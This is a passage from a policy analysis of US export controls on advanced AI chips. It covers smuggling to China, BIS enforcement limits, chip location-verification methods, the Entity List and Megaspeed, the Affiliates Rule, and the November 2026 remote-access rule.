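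The asking price for an H200 server in mainland China reportedly tripled to about $900,000 in the year to October 2026, which is the best hint of a change in the premium. If one cost $300,000 elsewhere throughout that year, the premium rose from zero to 200 percent. The true increase was probably smaller, because the $300,000 figure is based on 2024 H100 prices and world prices may have risen too. The arrests in Texas, Manhattan and Taiwan may have reduced the supply, but Beijing was also holding back legal H200s.

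No published estimate compares smuggling under a narrow rule with smuggling under a broad one. Epoch AI thinks smuggling increased from 2024 to 2025 partly because tighter controls gave people more reason to smuggle, but it did not estimate how many chips would have been smuggled if the rules had stayed the same. The evidence so far shows that a control that covers few items can still lead to a great deal of smuggling. It does not show whether a longer list would have led to more.

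### BIS has few people to look

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, of which roughly $55 million went to enforcing export controls of every kind. Grunewald and Fist found that its enforcement budget had fallen when adjusted for inflation. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than nine times the enforcement budget for that year.

BIS has few staff where smugglers operate. In 2024 and 2025, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In May 2024, it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also limited its investigations inside China.

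The White House asked for $313 million for the agency for fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even the larger sum would not fully close the gap between the agency's duties and its resources.

BIS therefore depends on sellers to check their customers. But an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so a company that learns more about its customers may also take on more legal risk. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters to follow up warning signs and not to avoid information on purpose. However, neither Nvidia nor a server maker is responsible for what a reseller does later unless it knew that the reseller planned to divert the goods.

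Company checks sometimes work but can also fail. Townhall's *Donald Trump Understands Real Power* (2026) reports that the attempted purchase of 750 servers in 2023, mentioned earlier, fell through after the chip manufacturer could not verify the supposed user in Thailand. In another case, an order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person, but the broker had prepared by renting space in a Malaysian data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks before going to China.

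### Checking chips one by one

AI chips should be easier to police than most smuggled goods. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, and a small number of companies build its chips into servers. The chips also have serial numbers and are expensive enough to justify inspecting them individually. At $50,000 a chip, an eight-chip server costs $400,000, so a $1,000 inspection would add 0.25 percent to the cost.

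This is an advantage of a control that is narrow by item. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips would fill only 17,500 eight-chip servers, which inspectors could check if they knew where to look. To give inspectors that information, Grunewald and Fist suggested requiring owners to tell BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or location abroad over three months.

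Avellar and Grunewald describe six chip location checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Their ratings of these checks are their own judgements.

| Method | Rating | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Low | Trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Forged papers and hidden resales |
| On-site inspections | High | Visit the data centre and compare serial numbers | High cost and staged equipment |
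| Remote cameras | Medium | Watch live video from fixed cameras | Fake video |
| Guided video tours | Medium | Tell staff with a camera where to go and what to open | Fake video, though unexpected requests make it harder |
| Random returns | High | Demand that the owner send in particular chips at short notice | Swapped serial numbers and the need for a registry |
| Reply timing | High | Measure how quickly a chip answers a known server | No information before installation, and network tricks |

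The Supermicro case shows why an inspection can fail despite its high rating. Prosecutors say the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers for the company's auditors in August 2025 and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies. An inspector who compared only the numbers could have found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and, for a stronger check that an empty box could not pass, verifying a running chip's identity with a secret key stored inside it.

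BIS could check a large owner without visiting by asking it to return randomly chosen chips. If an owner has sent 40 percent of its chips to China and BIS asks for 10, the chance that the owner still has all 10 is about 0.6 percent (0.6 to the power of 10). Small thefts are harder to catch. If only 5 percent of the chips are missing, the owner has a 60 percent chance of passing the same check, and BIS would need to request 59 chips to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

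Data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a research centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s each year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They would also require owners to use an established courier, because a smuggler might still fly a chip back from China in time.

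Location verification usually means timing a chip's replies. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers using its secret key so that another machine cannot impersonate it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out China. To rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, it would have to answer a nearby server within a millisecond or two, because the border is so close.

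Ordinary network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so many legitimate owners will fail if the limit is too strict. A chip in China with an unusually direct cable may pass if the limit is too loose. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could take over one of the trusted servers. They recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

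The method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has been developing its own. But the method doesn't work on a chip that is still in a box, so a buyer could claim that missing chips were in storage. To address this, Grunewald and Fist propose requiring owners to verify each chip's location within a month of shipment.

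Even a perfect location check would not recover a chip or stop it from working. It would show BIS which chips had disappeared and who had sold them, but smugglers can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. A check that applied only to exported chips could also miss Hsu's route, because his chips entered the market as domestic sales. Avellar and Grunewald draw a similar lesson from nuclear inspections in Iraq, where inspectors focused on particular facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

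Whistleblowers could reveal smuggling that inspections miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give them 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from their tips. The bill passed the Senate and went to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The reward could be especially useful for AI chips because a single large shipment can lead to a very large fine.

### The Chip Security Act

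The Chip Security Act, a separate bill, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but reports differ on how far they had got by November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) stated that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* described a ban on chip exports as only a proposed Senate amendment as of 23 November and noted that the House-passed version had nothing similar.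 The House had passed its version on 22 July, before the Senate had begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two reports may describe different stages of a Senate text that was still changing.

In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed by December to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. The measure was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

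The version Eastland describes would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or a system for monitoring inventory. The second could be open to the same deception as the Supermicro inspections if it relied on owners' records or stickers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But in December Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its software, which can report the chips' location for American government audits.

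## Controls on named buyers and their subsidiaries

The Entity List, BIS's list of named buyers, restricts sales by customer, whereas performance limits on chips restrict them by product. Many entries cover every item under American export rules, so the list is narrow by buyer but broad by item. The obvious way for a listed buyer to evade these controls is to order under another name.

### How a company gets on the list

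The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started the Entity List in 1997 because of concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons, and later added other threats to national security and foreign policy. Its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains how organisations are added and removed. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decisions. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. It can add a name by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one.

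A listing traditionally covered only the named organisation and anything that was legally part of it, such as a branch office in the same country, even if the branch used a different name. It did not cover subsidiaries, because they are legally separate companies, or new companies that the firm set up after it was listed. BIS acknowledged that listed firms could use new companies to deceive exporters, and that it spent a lot of effort pursuing these companies.

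BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but added six of its subsidiaries only in March 2025, according to *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* (Tom's Hardware). *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) describes a smaller firm, Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

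A list like this needs constant updating. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025 it added none for 13 months. At the earlier pace, it would have added names about 11 times in that period. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

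### Megaspeed

The pause ended with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that built data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. Its history shows that listing a company can take a long time even when officials already know its name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | An offshoot of a Chinese gaming company changes its name to Megaspeed |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
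| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive; Nvidia puts it on an internal "no sell" list |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Nvidia hardware worth over $800 million reaches Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce and Justice departments publish a joint statement about the investigation |
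| 23 November 2026 | BIS announces the listing of Megaspeed and six other firms |

Most of the investigation's dates come from the joint statement, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. The statement announced no charges.

Reported figures for Megaspeed's purchases have risen over time. In October 2025, Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relayed a New York Times figure of roughly $2 billion. A CNN report on Scripps News put purchases of chips and equipment from Nvidia at more than $4 billion, and NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites Bloomberg's figure of $4.6 billion. Reuters later examined 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and found $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3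 billion AI deals*. That total counts contracts, which may not all have been delivered, so it does not contradict the lower figures.

American officials suspect that Megaspeed passed chips to unauthorised Chinese buyers. Singapore is investigating whether people connected with the company made false declarations about where its servers would end up. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it hired an American law firm to verify its compliance. The documents Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

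Some of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems under an agreement to supply computing power. This may have been a lawful workaround if Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and only rented them to Alibaba, but it was diversion if Megaspeed sent them to China without a licence. BIS listed Apex as well. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of American rules.

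The group received $800 million of Nvidia hardware months after the company went on Nvidia's own no-sell list, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Most of the hardware contained Blackwell chips, according to shipping records. Megaspeed's records include an order for Blackwell systems at about $3.5 million each. If these were racks of 72 chips, a common configuration, $800 million would buy about 17,000 chips.

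Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. A voluntary block does not bind other companies that sell servers containing Nvidia's chips, whereas an Entity List entry binds every seller. But if BIS had listed only the parent in June 2025, the listing would not have covered the Malaysian subsidiary, a legally separate company, for most of those five months. BIS would have needed to list the subsidiary too, as it eventually did.

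The evidence against Megaspeed may have been too weak for criminal charges in 2025, but the committee needed only reasonable cause. It acted only after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive put the company in the news and the Treasury secretary complained publicly about the delay. This suggests the obstacle was at least partly political.

Even then, people disagreed about what the listing did. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the usual footnote extending a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. This matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance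 chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under American jurisdiction worldwide. The omission could still matter for weaker foreign-made chips.

### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

Huawei is too well known to escape the list by changing its name. It has been on the list since 2019, and the foreign direct product rule of August 2020 barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without an American licence. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chiplet made by TSMC, a piece of silicon that a manufacturer combines with others in one package.

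TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei and was not on the Entity List until BIS added it in January 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips. Huawei's newer 910C processor uses two of them, so that would be enough for about a million processors, before manufacturing losses.

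TSMC would have had trouble spotting the problem by checking its customer's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained in its January foundry rule why checking the product was also difficult. Since 2023, BIS had told chip factories to be suspicious of products that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. But a chip with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a controlled product. Contracts could also forbid a factory from studying the customer's design files.

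The January 2025 rule therefore relies heavily on approved and authorised designers. BIS approves some designers individually. Until April 2026, a designer could also qualify as "authorised" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent in a restricted country and agreed to supply information for BIS. Since then, such a designer has also had to apply for approval, and its authorised status lapses 180 days after it applies.

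A list of approved designers reverses the logic of the Entity List, which names banned buyers. A new front company starts on neither list, so it can evade the Entity List until BIS discovers it, but its absence from the approved list counts against it immediately. Honest newcomers also have to prove themselves. That burden is easier to justify for advanced chips, which few firms design, than it would be for ordinary electronics. BIS tightened the controls on factories and packaging firms again in November 2026, the National Law Review reports.

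### Customers who can't hide, and customers who can

The case of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shows a different way around a listing. After BIS added one of its customers to the Entity List, the company moved the assembly and testing of partly American-made equipment to South Korea to avoid losing business, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its compliance staff then treated the finished machines as Korean products. Foreign products can fall outside American rules if they contain only a small share of controlled American content. BIS said the staff had borrowed the wrong legal test from customs law and that the machines still counted as American.

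In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum and twice the value of the equipment sold, which Gerut puts at $126 million. If half of that $126 million was profit, the sales would have been profitable on average if the chance of the full penalty was below 25 percent. When the maximum fine is twice the price, the break-even chance is half the profit margin. This calculation applies only to a seller that knowingly breaks the rule, and BIS's account describes a legal error.

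The customer's identity was not in doubt, however, because a company that runs a chip factory and needs years of equipment deliveries can hardly pretend to be someone else. The pressure to evade the listing therefore fell on the seller. Listings should work better against such buyers than against trading firms. The North Korean sanctions cases showed a similar contrast between ships and trading companies.

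Universities seem able to hide their identity from sellers fairly well. In July 2025 the American company Cadence Design Systems admitted selling chip-design tools to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier reports that Cadence's lawyers noticed the connection and worked to end the relationship, but the company still sold to another associated organisation. The combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

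Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has been on the list since 2001, apparently bought its chips openly. CNN found procurement records on the university's website showing that it bought four H200 chips for $250,000 in October 2026. It paid $62,500 per chip, about twice the $30,000 assumed earlier for a legal H200. The university later deleted the records. The listing did not stop a military-linked university from getting a few chips, but four are far too few to train a leading AI model. The records do not show how many more it would have bought without the controls.

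### The Affiliates Rule

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to cover unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extends a listing only to foreign firms that listed parties own at least half of, directly or indirectly, and it adds those parties' stakes together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a foreign firm and another owns 20 percent, the firm needs the same licences as its owners. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

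The rule also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm C, the rule covers C. If C owns half of firm D, the rule covers D too, although the listed company's indirect share of D is only 25 percent. But if the listed company owns 49 percent of C, neither C nor anything C owns is automatically covered.

| Ownership | Listed parties' effective share | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
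| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| One listed company owns 49% | 49% | No |
| A firm half owned by a listed company owns 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A firm 49% owned by a listed company owns 100% | 49% | No |
| A listed company owns all of an American firm | 100% | No |

The National Law Review notes that the test is based on ownership, not control. A listed company could keep 49 percent of a firm, appoint most of its board and leave the other shares with a friendly investor. BIS would treat the connection as a warning sign requiring more checks, and it could still list the firm by name. Even so, the 50 percent threshold gives companies a limit to stay below, as the performance limits did for chip designers.

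Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, already falls below the line. Inspur owns one-third of its parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Aivres sold servers with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company whose client was a Shanghai startup, and lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the deal complied with the rules at the time. Even if Inspur owned all of Aivres, the Affiliates Rule would not cover it, because Aivres is an American company.

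The rule was in force for only about six weeks before Washington suspended it on 10 November 2025, in return for China's suspension of its new controls on rare earth minerals. When the two governments extended their trade truce, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the rule reduced evasion, especially as a temporary licence allowed some sales to newly covered firms during that time. The episode shows that a broad control on buyers can be hard to keep when the rival has something to bargain with. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule covered about 20,000 more companies in China alone, which gave Beijing a strong reason to want it removed.

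### The headquarters test

BIS already had a broader ownership test for advanced AI chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, wherever the company operates. The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia even if no part of the group is on the Entity List.

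Such a subsidiary cannot escape the controls by changing its name, and they apply without BIS having to discover it and hold a vote. But exporters were briefly unsure whether the test still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations before BIS stopped enforcing that rule's new requirements. Crowell & Moring reports that BIS settled the question only on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement had remained in force throughout.

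Buyers can get round the headquarters test by using a company without a Chinese parent. Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese company, but Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that a former Megaspeed executive took a controlling stake in 2023. The test depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a company controlled by an individual may fall outside it. A joint venture controlled by a Malaysian partner might too. A Chinese firm could also rent chips from an independent data centre, at least until BIS extended the headquarters test to large-scale remote computing in November 2026.

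### Who does the checking

Checking a customer against a published list is quick, and most lawful buyers never notice the list. Finding out who owns a customer is much harder, particularly when the customer is a private company in a place with poor records. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer, but not how much, must determine the size of the stake, get a licence or find an exemption. BIS can penalise an exporter for an illegal sale even if the exporter did not know who owned the buyer.

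The official estimate misses much of this burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain* (2025) calculated that suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year would spare exporters 245 licence applications, or about one for every 80 of the estimated 20,000 Chinese companies the rule covered. The figure excludes the cost of investigating customers who turn out to be unaffected and the lawful sales that nervous exporters give up.

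Even large companies have trouble with complicated rules. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sensors and software that its subsidiaries made in Germany and sold for Huawei's use. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS thought Bosch's small American export compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the foreign direct product rule when it changed in 2020. The New York Times reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

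The cost of checking ownership matters much less when the goods are expensive. If tracing a customer's owners cost $5,000, it would add about 0.14 percent to the price of a $3.5 million rack of AI chips, but 50 percent to a $10,000 order for laboratory equipment. A headquarters test limited to advanced chips therefore burdens trade less than an ownership rule that also covers ordinary goods.

For ordinary goods, a list of names is cheaper for exporters, but BIS has to keep it current, and a front company can buy freely until BIS finds it. BIS can shorten the time a front company has to buy by listing subsidiaries together with their parent and by acting on reasonable suspicion without waiting for a criminal case. The Megaspeed listing covered parent and subsidiaries together, and it came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

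## The worldwide chip licence of 2025 and the rule that replaced it

If every buyer in a country needs a licence, a front company there cannot escape the controls by taking a new name. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this requirement to the whole world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In November 2026 the administration replaced the rule with licence requirements for five more countries and a worldwide control on data centres that rent computing power to companies from restricted countries.

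### A licence for every destination

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to keep even small quantities of advanced chips from the Chinese military and intelligence services with its earlier chip controls. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the aim of keeping the large clusters that train the most advanced models in countries where diversion was unlikely. The framework required a licence to send a top-tier chip anywhere, but exempted much of the ordinary trade. It also controlled some model weights.

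BIS argued that a worldwide licence requirement was the most effective way to deal with diversion, because Chinese companies had been using subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Officials would also learn through licensing where chips were and who was using them. BIS thought some risk remained even when an approved buyer was in an allied country with strong export controls.

Eighteen allies got the easiest terms: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of them could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them on without permission and would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. Its ultimate parent also had to be based in one of the eighteen, so a Polish company's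 German subsidiary did not qualify. BIS kept its presumption of denial for restricted countries.

Everyone else faced limits on quantity.

| Limit for countries in the middle | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
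| One approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A government could get up to double its country's allocation by promising to protect the chips. A data-centre operator could avoid the country limit by applying for approved status and accepting security conditions. BIS set the operators' allowances to keep their clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models. Large companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a single approval to build almost anywhere. However, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power inside that group of countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

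These limits would have obstructed the kind of bulk purchase that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. Even if all of the roughly 80,000 chips had been H100s, they would have exceeded a country's normal three-year allocation, so the buyer would probably have had to seek approved status and let officials inspect its data centres.

Small orders were easier to exploit. Each company could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, so 83 shell companies could have bought 140,000, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the total smuggled in 2024. To limit this risk, BIS required exporters to sell directly to the company that would own the chips, obtain its statement that it was still under its annual limit, and send the statement to BIS within 30 days. This would have given officials a shell company's name even if the company lied about its purchases.

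### Objections, and a rule without a record

The rule mostly burdened buyers who had no plans to supply China. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to the Allied powers' rationing system in the First World War. The law firm thought companies from India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates would be at a significant disadvantage, because those without approved status would have to race one another for their country's quota.

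Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favoured group, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission objected, and Nvidia called the rule misguided. BIS gave similar reasons when it abandoned the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status.

Countries in the rule's middle tier had few other places to buy comparable chips in 2025, so the rule might not have driven many of them to other suppliers at first. Judging by the satellite controls, they would probably have switched later, since European manufacturers took some years to offer products without American parts. Competitors can also see from a published quota which customers will be short of chips.

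The rule produced no record of evasion against which to test these predictions. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Prosecutors allege a burst of Supermicro shipments in the weeks before the deadline. That is consistent with a rush to beat it, but the timing may be a coincidence.

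The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to decide whether the announcement of non-enforcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn regulations.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could often rent the best chips even though they could not buy them. As BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China, though some of the chips were probably diverted.

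In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He also named ByteDance as a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google. These were remarks in a discussion, and he did not break down the Malaysian total by customer.

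Lawyers thought the Aivres sale, which served a Shanghai startup through an Indonesian telecoms company, was legal at the time, but whether such rentals were always legal is now disputed. The 2023 headquarters test covered chips "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether a chip in Jakarta was "for" a Shanghai company that only rented its computing power. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations. According to National Law Review, the agency now holds that the 2023 wording always covered these rentals.

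That claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which presents the restriction on data centres as a new control that extends existing ones, and gives operators time to get licences for services they already provide. WilmerHale adds that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to expand its powers. Large-scale renting was therefore probably a lawful workaround before November 2026, except where it supported weapons or military intelligence. If BIS is right, people evaded the earlier rule far more than anyone counted.

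Legal renting probably replaced some smuggling but did not end it, since smuggling was heavy in 2024 and 2025. Some buyers may have wanted chips that no foreign provider or government could switch off. For Washington, this makes renting less harmful than smuggling, because the US government can order a data centre to stop its service but cannot retrieve a server from Shenzhen.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

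The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to act at all.

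Exporters need a licence to knowingly supply a data centre that gives restricted-country companies more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s or five 72-chip racks of B200s. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, a cluster at the limit draws about one megawatt. The three gigawatts that Patel described could power nearly 3,000 such clusters.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to own the same chips in the same foreign building.

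The duties continue after the sale. National Law Review explains that a data centre's owner or operator must get permission if it later starts providing restricted companies with computing power above the limit, even if the chips arrived lawfully for other customers. Exporters must warn buyers of this and keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers. If a data centre refuses to supply that information, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

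Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, BIS may restrict their future supplies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

"Commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, need no licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But recommender systems and language models can run on the same kinds of chip, so a company could say a cluster is for recommendations and use it for language models, and an inspection might not reveal the difference, as with the computers of the 1990s.

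The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on the chips.

Accounts differ on the United Arab Emirates. BIS names only the five countries in its summary of the new destinations, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Probably only the exception is new. BIS extended its chip controls to a group of countries that includes the UAE in October 2023, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* reports that exports to most of the Middle East still required licences in May 2025. The Diffusion Rule had formally replaced those regional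 requirements with a worldwide one, so BIS had to restore them when it repealed the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes.

### Splitting, moving and using middlemen

A Chinese company could stay just under a fixed limit by renting 700 H100s, or 11.1 million TPP, from each of ten data centres, for a total of 7,000. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centres". Katten explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance work among themselves or copy data so as to operate as a single system.

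The test should work well against splitting a training run across sites. The chips that train one large model must constantly exchange results, so ten sites that trained it together would be linked almost by definition. The test should work less well when the sites only run a finished model, because each could hold its own copy and answer its own users without communicating with the others. Copying the same model to every site might count as linking them. Sending users to whichever site is least busy almost certainly would, but a careful company could avoid doing that.

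Lawyers also describe the limit in slightly different ways. Katten refers to computing power for a restricted-country "company", while Legal 500 uses the plural. If each customer has its own allowance, one data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese firms without a licence, but it would need one if BIS adds their use together.

Staying under the limit would slow a developer down without stopping it. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 total 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit of 12 million. The same training on a cluster just below the limit would take about 2.7 times as long. That delay would hurt a company trying to keep up with rivals that use far larger clusters, but it would matter less to one reproducing an older result.

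As chips improve, fewer of them will also be needed to reach the limit, and they will cost less in total if the price of computing falls. In the 1990s, this problem forced the government to raise its limit on computers five times in six years. The Diffusion Rule's schedule let an approved operator's allowance grow eightfold by 2027, whereas the 12 million TPP limit stays the same until BIS changes it.

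Moving to another country may help a smuggler, but not a company that wants to rent chips, because the data-centre control applies everywhere. Once Malaysian buyers need licences, a smuggler can set up a front company in a country where buyers don't need them, much as traders supplying Russia routed goods through its neighbours. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the White House, but officials first have to notice that the trade has moved. The Diffusion Rule would have required permission in the new country from the start, except for small orders.

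BIS also wants other governments to act against evasion before it has to. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. Early's study of sanctions suggests that valuable allies may doubt such threats.

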